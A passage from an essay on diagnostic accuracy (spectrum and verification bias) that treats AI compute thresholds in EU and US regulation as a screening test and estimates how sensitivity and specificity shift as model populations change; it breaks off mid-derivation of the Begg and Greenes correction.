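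Part of the gap between the two settings came from the people reading the smears, who normally knew the patient's history. When two pathologists read the same smears without that information and settled their disagreements, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the referral clinic. The gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 14.

Unlike Mulherin and Miller, Elie and Coste speak of spectrum bias only when the variation between groups also changes the test's likelihood ratios. The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, is the equivalent factor for a negative result. They define it this way because a doctor's decision depends on the probability of disease after the test. With the combined figures, a doctor would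 calculate a 33% chance of disease after a positive smear in screening and 93% in the referral clinic, when the true chances are about 40% and 79%.

However, the two likelihood ratios together mathematically determine any informative test's sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity or specificity really differs between two groups, at least one likelihood ratio must differ too. Elie and Coste's distinction can therefore separate differences that show up clearly in the likelihood ratios from those too small for a study to detect there, but it cannot identify a real spectrum effect that leaves both ratios unchanged. In their analysis, age affected the smear test's sensitivity and specificity but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios in normal readings.

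### Cases near the cut-off

Many diseases have no natural division into mild and severe. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre, and people's true levels can be anywhere above or below that threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this situation. Each person has a true value, X, and has the disease if X is at least 7. The test gives an estimate of X, called Z, which contains some error.

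Measurement errors matter most for people near the cutoff. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person with a true value of 7.1 has the disease but has about a 42% chance of a reading below 7. For a person at 8.5, the chance is about 0.1%. Each true value therefore has its own sensitivity, and the overall sensitivity is the average across everyone at 7 or above, so it depends on how many of them are close to 7.

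In the first simulation, X followed a single bell curve, and Usher-Smith and colleagues moved the whole curve up or down while keeping the cut-off at 7. Moving it down made the disease rarer. The people who still had it were mostly just above the cut-off, so the test missed a larger share of them and sensitivity fell. People without the disease were, on average, further below the cut-off, so specificity rose. Across the simulation, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. As the disease became rarer, a positive result became stronger evidence for it and a negative result weaker evidence against it.

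In the second simulation, the distribution of X had two peaks, one of mostly healthy people and one of mostly ill people, with few people in between. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation at the same prevalence. Prevalence alone is therefore not enough to predict a test's accuracy.

A study can create two humps by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy controls from the community. In the family doctor's case, the hospital study's 97% came from the simulated population with two humps, and the general-population figures came from the simulated population with a single bell curve. Usher-Smith and colleagues also give the example of evaluating a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic. The pregnant women there would mostly be well past the earliest weeks, and the others would mostly be friends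 and relatives who were clearly not pregnant. In the wider community, some women would be in the very early stages, when pregnancy is harder to detect.

### Evidence from real tests

*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) comes close to isolating the spectrum effect. It compared patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Two experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from both countries under a microscope for *Helicobacter pylori*, a common stomach bacterium. The reference standard was a PCR test, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Microscopy detected 100 of the 104 infections in the Portuguese group, a sensitivity of 96%, but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican group, or 66%. Prevalence can hardly explain the gap, since PCR detected the infection in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambican ones.

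Lunet and colleagues suggest that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs, which would make the infection easier to miss. Among the infections that both methods detected, 21% were mild in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal. This fits the explanation, but the infections that the microscope missed have no density score, so the study has no direct evidence that they involved fewer bacteria. The two countries' laboratories also prepared the samples for PCR differently. Lunet and colleagues argue that if PCR missed some of the Mozambican infections as a result, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower.

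The classes can also be based on traits other than severity, such as sex. Barton and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease with an estimated sensitivity of 64% in men and 30% in women, although the figure for women came from a sample of only 37.

Studies of the same test can also disagree because they recruited different patients. In a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, which Pavlou and colleagues summarise, accuracy in studies of women with symptoms was 14 times as high as in studies of women without symptoms, and twice as high as in studies that included both. A sensitivity of 80% can't rise 14-fold, so these multiples only make sense for a measure with no upper limit, usually the diagnostic odds ratio (the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one). A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16.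 Fourteen times that is 224, which corresponds to about 94% for both, so the difference is still large but smaller than "14 times" suggests.

Case-control studies, which recruit people with and without the disease separately, are especially prone to this problem because they tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls. This inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Pavlou and colleagues report that a 1999 review of 184 diagnostic test studies by Lijmer and colleagues found that case-control designs overstated performance threefold compared with cohort designs, which recruit everyone from one population. If the threefold figure is a ratio of diagnostic odds ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would appear to have about 87% for both.

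Even without a case-control design, researchers can narrow the range of patients, for instance by leaving out difficult cases. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, looked for effects of study design in systematic reviews published between January 1999 and April 2002. Pavlou and colleagues report the result of an analysis of 31 meta-analyses, in which studies that did not enrol patients consecutively overstated accuracy by 50%. In their example of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg, a study that enrolled consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, while studies without consecutive enrolment found a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%. Excluding complex patients or ambiguous scans could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the studies.

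The largest body of evidence concerns prevalence, which researchers record more often than the severity of each case. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, excluding case-control studies because their prevalence is artificial. They ranked the studies within each meta-analysis by prevalence and divided them into four groups. The odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds that it correctly cleared a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high. By these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest group would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

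This is the pattern of the first simulation, but it has other possible causes. Murad and colleagues note that the distortion from an imperfect reference standard may change with prevalence. Studies may also have used different cutoffs to define the disease. Prevalence cannot be the direct cause, because researchers calculate sensitivity only from people with the disease and specificity only from people without it. High prevalence more likely indicates a different kind of patient, such as people already referred to a specialist.

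The direction of the effect is less certain for any single test. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in only one of every three. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern, which Murad and colleagues think may reflect the smaller amount of data. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, so the average effect gives little indication of how well a published figure will apply to a different population.

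### When sensitivity stays the same

Sensitivity is therefore not, in general, a fixed property of a test. Barton and colleagues go further and argue that sensitivity is not well defined without a specified group of people. In their hypothetical example, 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor, and a test detects this antibody perfectly. The test's sensitivity for the disease is then 80%. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common in patients whose disease began later in childhood, so the test would be less sensitive among those whose disease began earlier, although it responds to the antibody in the same way in everyone.

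Sensitivity stays the same across populations if the test is equally likely to detect every kind of case, because the weights in the average then don't matter. This is true of a perfect test, and it could be true of an imperfect one if the disease is either present or absent, with no degrees, and the errors are unrelated to anything about the patient. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that such conditions are rarely met. They also require people with and without the disease to be equally likely to receive a wrong result, but the formulas don't need this. A test that misses 30% of every kind of case and raises false alarms for 5% of every kind of healthy person has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% in any population.

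Sensitivity also stays the same if the mix of cases does, even when the test detects some kinds far better than others. A hospital can reasonably use a figure measured at another hospital with very similar patients. Sensitivity depends on the mix of people who have the condition and specificity on the mix of people who don't, so one can stay the same while the other changes. If a second hospital sees the same range of heart failure but many more people with kidney failure, a blood marker that responds to both could keep its sensitivity and lose much of its specificity. Changes in the mix can also cancel out by chance, but nobody could know this without measuring each class separately.

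When the mix does change, researchers can sometimes correct for it. Mulherin and Miller recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, so that users can weight the subgroup figures to fit the new population. In the cervical smear study, this would mean using 70% for a programme that screens only women without an earlier abnormal result. The correction needs enough cases in each class for a reliable estimate, and it assumes that cases within a class are alike in every population. It also requires an estimate of each class's share of the disease in the new population, including undiagnosed cases. If the original study included no cases of a class, it provides no Se(k) for that class, and reweighting the other classes cannot supply one.

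## Which models compute thresholds were calibrated on, and which they meet

To adjust a test's accuracy for a new mix of cases, researchers need to know which cases the original study measured. In medicine, researchers calibrate a cut-off by trying several values on people whose true condition they know, then choosing the value that best balances missed cases against false alarms. Governments appear to have chosen the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 without any such study of AI models. The people who set these figures had the largest general models of 2023 in mind, so the thresholds are "calibrated" only in a loose sense.

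### Where the two numbers came from

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper on managing the dangers of the most capable models, includes a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold appears in an appendix on how regulators could decide which models might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The appendix calls a rule covering every foundation model above a certain amount of compute "one simple approach", and gives 10^26 as an example. It argues that compute correlates with the likelihood that a broadly capable model will be dangerous. This correlation is a reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't favour 10^26 over 10^25 or 10^27.

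The same appendix says that no broadly capable model appeared to have such capabilities yet. If so, nobody could have measured any threshold's sensitivity at the time, because there were no hazardous models to test it on. Specificity could be measured, but any threshold set above the compute of every existing model automatically has 100% specificity.

President Biden's executive order adopted 10^26 three months later, and Heim and Koessler note that it did so with future models in mind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts that in February 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that also defined frontier models by their compute. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the bill also required a cost of at least $100 million, and no publicly available model met its test. KSL also reports that the people who wrote such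 rules consider them an imperfect way to separate the best current systems from the next generation. The governor vetoed the bill, but California's 2025 statute uses the order's figure and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

The EU's figure came out of negotiation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary on the December 2023 political agreement, reports that compute entered the talks late and that negotiators debated values from 10^21 to 10^26. *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a negotiating text from that month, already contains the presumption at 10^25. The commentary traces the idea to the July 2023 paper but finds it unclear whether that paper's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" are the same as the EU's "high impact capabilities".

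The European Commission says the threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". It gave a similar explanation at a press briefing in December 2023, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, and added that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would cover particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. Heim and Koessler report that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the threshold, and that outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. None of these accounts mentions anyone checking whether models below the threshold had the capabilities in question.

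Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, writes that none of the policies justifies its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. After the AI Act became law, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts between August and October 2024, still described it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

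The basis for the EU's lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP is more visible. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that Commission experts analysed eight reference models, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. These examples show how much compute it takes to train small models, but not which models are dangerous.

In October 2025, 22 months after negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold, a report for the Commission's research centre proposed a method for labelling models independently of compute. In the report, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining several benchmarks into a single capability score. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many related scores into a few. A model would have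 high-impact capabilities if it scored above a reference model chosen by the regulator. Such scores could serve as a reference standard for the EU's relative target, but not for a named dangerous capability.

### What researchers have measured, and on which models

The argument for a compute threshold links compute to loss, loss to capabilities, and capabilities to risk. Researchers have studied the first two links on different groups of models and have hardly studied the third.

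| Link | Where researchers have measured it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | General models, for a given design and training method | Newer training methods; biological models, which few scaling studies cover |
| Loss to capability | General models on benchmark tasks | Tasks on which larger models do worse; sudden jumps |
| Capability to risk | Very little data | Users, attackers and society's defences |

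Some of the irregularities in the second link may be less serious than they look. Heim and Koessler note that performance on some tasks fell as models grew, then rose again as they grew further. They also say a jump in ability may partly reflect the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for exact answers can show a jump where a finer measure would show steady progress. Hooker, however, argues that despite a large literature, researchers remain bad at predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale, and a regulator needs that prediction to choose a threshold.

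On the third link, Heim and Koessler acknowledge that more capable models may also fail less often and be harder to trick, and that there is not enough data to say whether the risk from failures rises or falls overall. A screen for a named capability does not depend on this link, which is another reason to prefer that target.

Even a strong overall correlation between compute and capability may be weak near the threshold. Suppose that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of a model's "effective compute", which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training method. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

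log(effective compute) = log(compute) + log(efficiency).

Suppose also that compute and efficiency vary independently, with compute spread evenly over c powers of ten and efficiency over e powers of ten. The variance of an even spread is its width squared, divided by 12, so the share of the variation in capability that compute explains is

c² / (c² + e²).

If efficiency varies tenfold (e = 1) and compute ranges from 10^21 to 10^26 (c = 5), compute explains 25/26 of the variation, or 96%. Among models between 10^25 and 10^26 (c = 1), it explains only half. If efficiency varies a hundredfold, the two figures drop to 86% and 20%. These spreads are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Comparing very small models with very large ones produces a strong correlation, but the screen makes most of its mistakes among models closer to the threshold.

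### General models that need less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. The range is so wide that a regulator can't be sure whether a threshold will last for years or months.

For a fixed threshold, algorithmic progress changes the mix of hazardous models. Let K be the smallest amount of compute that can produce a dangerous capability, M the compute of the largest training runs and T a threshold between them. If the hazardous models are spread evenly between K and M on a logarithmic scale, then

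sensitivity = log(M / T) / log(M / K).

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the largest training runs use 10^27 FLOP, and a hazardous capability at first requires exactly 10^25 FLOP. The screen then catches every hazardous model. Two years later the capability requires less compute, so the screen catches a smaller share of hazardous models, even though the threshold and the existing models haven't changed.

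| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Sensitivity after two years | The same, if the largest runs also grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 68% | 77% |
| By a factor of 60 | 36% | 47% |

The last column uses the growth rate that Heim and Koessler report for past training runs. Larger runs raise sensitivity because they add hazardous models that the screen catches easily. The assumption of an even spread probably overstates sensitivity. Far more developers can afford a small run than a large one, so hazardous models might cluster at the bottom of the range.

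Heim and Koessler call such efficiency gains natural progress rather than circumvention. The distinction matters to a regulator who wants to know whether developers are gaming the rule, but it does not affect sensitivity, because the screen misses a hazardous model below the threshold whatever its developer intended.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She credits better training data, better optimisation and techniques applied after the main training run. On a public leaderboard of open models, she finds that a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters score below the best model under that size.

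However, parameter count is a poor guide to compute. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives the stated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 1 billion parameters but used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly nine times as much, because it trained for much longer. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used more compute per parameter, and some of Hooker's comparisons would look less dramatic if plotted by compute instead of parameters.

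Her examples show that size and performance are only loosely linked among smaller models, where nobody tried to calibrate the threshold. They don't show that the EU threshold misclassified any model. Heim and Koessler name none of these four models among those above 10^25, and if all four were below it, the threshold put them in the same category.

More recent scores support this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gives GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, a score of about 141 (uncertainty range 136 to 146). GPT-4, one of the models the EU used as a reference for its compute threshold, scores about 126. If the EU had defined its target as "at least as capable as GPT-4", GPT-5 nano would qualify. Without a published figure for its training compute, outsiders can't tell whether it meets the compute threshold.

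Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, that many models are probably above the threshold, while the Chinese model DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, he was describing both false alarms and misses.

### Distillation, later training and computation at use

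Some models get much of their capability from computation that a count of their own pre-training leaves out. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers.

The number of distilled models that a compute threshold misses depends on how the rule counts compute. If the rule includes the compute used for the original model, a model distilled from a flagged one is flagged too, however small it is. If it counts only the distilled model's own training, the same model can fall far below the threshold. The threshold's sensitivity can therefore change with the counting rule, even for the same set of models.

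If enhancements after pre-training are worth five to twenty times the original compute, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced model of 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That range overstates the problem for the EU if the EU set its threshold by looking at finished systems such as ChatGPT, as Heim and Koessler say regulators should. Those systems already include enhancements, so only techniques invented since 2023 would move models relative to the threshold.

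Heim and Koessler also doubt that enhancements will let small models overtake ones with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some enhancements work better on large models. If they are right, ranking models by compute still roughly ranks them by capability, so a compute threshold can still pick out the most advanced models. It could still miss models with a specific dangerous capability, because if every model improves by the same amount, more models below the threshold acquire that capability even though the ranking stays the same. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for this, which would cover only part of the range from five to twenty.

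Inference compute also matters, because the same model can be hazardous with a large budget and harmless with a small one. Ansari points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts it, although his figures for the size of the effect are illustrative, not measured. Barnett treats inference compute as a second dimension of capability. He adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of it, only the owners of large computer clusters may be able to produce them. A regulator would therefore be screening a model together with an inference budget, and a record of training compute doesn't include that budget.

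### Biological models

ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins and predict their structure and function. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) states that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. But at six operations per parameter per token, that training would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 165 times less. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half the stated figure but far closer to it. The stated figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version.

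The correction matters because the smallest version is the one that anyone can download. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger versions only through an online service with safety filters. If the smallest version took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, it used roughly 1/1,500 of the compute in the EU's main threshold. It would also fall below the 10^23 FLOP that the American order set for biological models and below the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues believe it exceeds that EU criterion tenfold.

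Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective and cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory trial of novices using language models, which measured what people could do. ESM3 shows that an advanced biological model can fall far below the threshold, but not that the threshold has missed a hazardous model.

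Compute may not rank biological models correctly. Heim and Koessler report that scaling laws for these tools are not well established and that other factors, such as data quality, matter much more than they do for general models. The tools need so little compute that a threshold low enough to flag them would also cover many developers. Sensitivity for this class could therefore remain poor at any threshold a regulator could enforce.

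### Small models, and the compute needed to run them

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, uses "low-compute" for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The paper measures how much computing power an attacker would need to run these models, but not how much was used to train them. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens of training to cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. Most models in this group are probably below the threshold, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

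Using leaderboard data on more than 5,000 open models, Puri finds that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year, though he acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. He then simulates disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on past cases, and estimates that ten Nvidia V100 chips could run any of them. Anyone can buy ten of these older chips second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, so the computing is affordable, but Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models of this size can carry out the campaigns.

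There is direct evidence that small models have some narrower abilities. In studies that Puri cites, people recognised fake images and synthetic speech from small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One of the speech models had fewer than 10 million parameters. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have almost no sensitivity for a target condition such as "can imitate a human voice convincingly". The EU did not choose its threshold to detect such abilities, and lowering it enough to catch these models would flag much of the AI industry.

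Puri found a related problem with the compute used to run models. Every ordinary commercial or academic workload he measured, such as recognising objects for self-driving cars, needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. If that holds generally, a screen based on the compute used to run models would flag harmless uses before harmful ones. The result can't be applied to training compute, because harmful models may not need less of it than harmless ones.

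### Large models that are not dangerous

Models that cross the threshold without having the target condition lower the threshold's specificity. Some are large but poorly trained, and others serve a harmless purpose. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whom KSL quotes, asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to need a model of 10^26 operations. The EU's exemption for specialised models removes one source of false alarms, but it does not cover harmless general models.

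The number of flagged general models has grown as computing has become cheaper. Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the chips for a 10^25 run would cost about $10 million, with an allowance for failed attempts, and those for a 10^26 run about $104 million. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, Clark's $10 million run would have cost about $5 million by the spring of 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

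These models can't all be among the most advanced, so many would be false alarms under the EU's relative standard. If the standard were a specific capability instead, their status would be unknown. Some may be harmless, but others may have acquired an ability that only the leading models had a year or two earlier. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that a threshold can flag large systems that present few risks and, at the same time, miss smaller ones that matter.

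### How the mix changes the invented figures

The invented population of 1,000 models shows what these changes could do to a threshold's accuracy. In class A, the large general models, the screen flags 36 of the 40 hazardous models and leaves 42 of the 60 harmless ones unflagged. Someone who studied only that class would report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Weighting each class's sensitivity by its share of the hazardous models gives the figure for the whole population:

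40/70 × 90% + 20/70 × 10% + 10/70 × 0% = 54%.

The specificity for the whole population is 98%, much higher than in class A, because classes B and C contain 870 harmless models, nearly all with too little compute to set off a false alarm. The screen is no better at telling harmless models from hazardous ones.

Suppose developers produce 60 more hazardous models in class B, the distilled and compute-efficient models, so that the class has 80 instead of 20. The screen still flags one in ten of them, so it catches 36 + 8 = 44 of 130 hazardous models, and sensitivity falls to 34%. A different change would be to add 50 large general models that are harmless but above the threshold.

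| Invented population | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 90% | 70% | 67% |
| All three classes | 54% | 98% | 63% |
| With 60 more hazardous models in class B | 34% | 98% | 67% |
| With 50 more harmless flagged models in class A | 54% | 93% | 35% |
| With both changes | 34% | 93% | 38% |

When class B grows, the positive predictive value rises slightly, from 63% to 67%, because the screen flags six of the new hazardous models and no additional harmless ones. A regulator who looked only at flagged models would think the screen had improved, even though the number of hazardous models it missed had risen from 32 to 86. The 50 harmless models sharply lower the positive predictive value and make the screen look much worse, although it misses no more hazardous models than before.

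Quoting the 90% for the whole population would be a textbook case of spectrum bias. Nobody has published such a figure for a real threshold, so in practice the error would be more informal. Someone would notice that GPT-4 and comparable models exceed the threshold and infer that dangerous models in general will too.

### The reply that specialised models are out of scope

A defender of compute thresholds can object that counting class C is unfair, because the laws are meant to cover only general-purpose models. A bowel cancer test doesn't fail by missing lung cancer. Heim and Koessler similarly limit their proposal to general-purpose models and leave many risks to other rules.

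The objection is partly sound. Excluding class C raises the screen's sensitivity from 54% to 63% (38 of 60 hazardous models). But most distilled and compute-efficient models are general-purpose, so class B remains in the population. If the number of hazardous models in class B grows to 80, sensitivity is 37% even without class C. A defender could reach 90% only by restricting the claim to large models, which would mean selecting the population by compute, the same quantity the screen measures.

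Leaving class C out also makes sense only if some other rule covers it, and the EU's rules may not. ESM3 generates proteins, so it probably does not count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines. Annex XIII of the AI Act, which guides the Commission's individual designations, lists biological sequences as a type of input. But Qureshi and colleagues point out that only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, so the Commission can't designate a model that isn't general-purpose. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the definition of a general-purpose model more broadly.

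The revoked American order set a lower threshold for biological models, which brought some specialised models into the screened population. Heim and Koessler report that by July 2024 one model was estimated to have crossed that threshold.

### The reply that dangers appear first in the largest models

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a stronger defence. It argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, though it concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. Companies are still scaling up, so new dangers should appear first in the largest models. A threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and that of its expected successor would pick out the models that evaluators should test for new abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

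This defence replaces sensitivity with the share of dangerous capabilities that first appear in a flagged model. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose ten dangerous capabilities emerge over several years, nine of them first in a flagged model, and developers then reproduce each one in nine models below the threshold. The screen gives early warning of 90% of the capabilities but catches only nine of the 100 hazardous models, a sensitivity of 9%.

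Early warning could be worth more than catching every later model, if people use the time to prepare. The time available depends on algorithmic progress. If a capability first takes R times the threshold's compute, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, then it comes within reach of unflagged models after

log R / log g years.

A capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.1 years to become achievable at a threshold of 10^25 if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and about seven months if it falls sixtyfold. People can use this delay to prepare only if evaluators recognise the capability when it first appears.

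*Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that offered 10^26 as an example threshold, conceded that, all else equal, the probability that a model below the threshold is dangerous increases over time. Sensitivity can therefore fall even if the timing defence holds, and a regulator who relies on that defence can't also claim that unflagged models remain safe.

The evidence used to defend compute thresholds comes from the overall performance of general language models. It does not extend easily to biology, where a specialised model can design proteins with far less compute than a leading language model uses. It is also weaker for abilities that depend on compute spent while the model is running, since a user with a large budget might draw a new ability out of a model that seemed unremarkable in its developer's tests.

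The two aims also require different thresholds. A threshold meant to catch the first model with a new capability can be just below the compute of the largest training runs, where it flags few models. Catching later models with that capability would require lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and it would then flag a growing number of harmless models.

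## Verification bias: what happens when only positives are checked

Researchers can find the cases a test missed only by giving the reference standard to people who tested negative, but few such people get it in ordinary practice. The reference standard is often expensive, unpleasant or risky, and doctors have little reason to order it after a negative result. Because the test's result influences who gets the reference standard, studies of such tests are prone to verification bias.

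Verification bias is partial when some people receive no reference standard, and differential when some receive a different one from the rest. Older articles call the partial form work-up bias or referral bias.

De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues describe several causes of partial verification in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Sometimes a negative result makes the reference standard impossible to apply. When a PET scan shows a bright spot that might be a spreading cancer, a doctor can biopsy that spot, but a clear scan shows nothing to biopsy. Sometimes applying the reference standard to everyone would be unethical. Angiography, an invasive way of imaging blood vessels, can show a clot in the lung but can also cause serious complications, so doctors will not perform it on patients at low risk. Patients can also miss the reference standard for unknown reasons, as did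 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy in one prostate study.

A review cited in Broemeling's *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### A screening study of 500 people

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy to the 100 people with abnormal scans, and 75 agree. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway.

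| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 60 |

The simplest analysis leaves out everyone who had no biopsy. Of the 55 people with confirmed cancer, 50 had abnormal scans, so the sensitivity appears to be 91%. Of the 60 without cancer, 35 had normal scans, so the specificity appears to be 58%.

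But people with abnormal scans make up 65% of those biopsied and only 20% of those screened. To correct for this, we can apply the cancer rate among biopsied people to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, so we estimate about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, so we estimate 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans.

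| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Normal | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 117 | 383 | 500 |

Sensitivity is now 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 350 out of 383, or 91%. The scan misses over 40% of cancers but raises few false alarms, which is the opposite of what the simple analysis suggested.

The size of the distortion depends on how unevenly doctors verify the two groups. Here they biopsied 75% of people with abnormal scans and 10% of people with normal ones, so a cancer that the scan caught was 7.5 times as likely to enter the data as a cancer that it missed. In general,

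caught / missed among the verified = (caught / missed among everyone) × (verification rate of positives / verification rate of negatives).

The scan actually caught about 1.33 cancers for each one it missed, but in the biopsy data this ratio is 7.5 times as high, or 10 to 1. For people without cancer, the ratio of correct results to errors is divided by 7.5 instead. The scan correctly cleared 10.5 of them for each false alarm, but the biopsy data contain only 1.4 for each false alarm.

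The two distortions cancel exactly in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is 14 before and after the correction. The large reviews of study design by Lijmer and by Rutjes used this ratio to compare studies. According to Pavlou and colleagues, the reviews found that partial verification multiplied the ratio by only 1.0 and 1.1. These results are not evidence that partial verification is harmless because, as Pavlou and colleagues warn, the ratio can hide errors that push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. In a real study of heart scans that they describe, correction changed the sensitivity from 98% to 65% and the specificity from 13% to 67%.

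The predictive values don't change either. In both analyses of the 500 people, 67% of those with abnormal scans have cancer and 88% of those with normal scans don't. De Groot and colleagues note that predictive values stay unbiased as long as the decision to verify depends only on the test result. A study that checks mainly positives can therefore give an accurate positive predictive value and a badly wrong sensitivity.

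### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published this way of scaling up the verified results in 1983. Its derivation shows exactly what the correction assumes. Let T+ and T− stand for a positive and a negative test, D for having the disease and V for receiving the reference standard. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive test given the disease, and Bayes' theorem expresses it as

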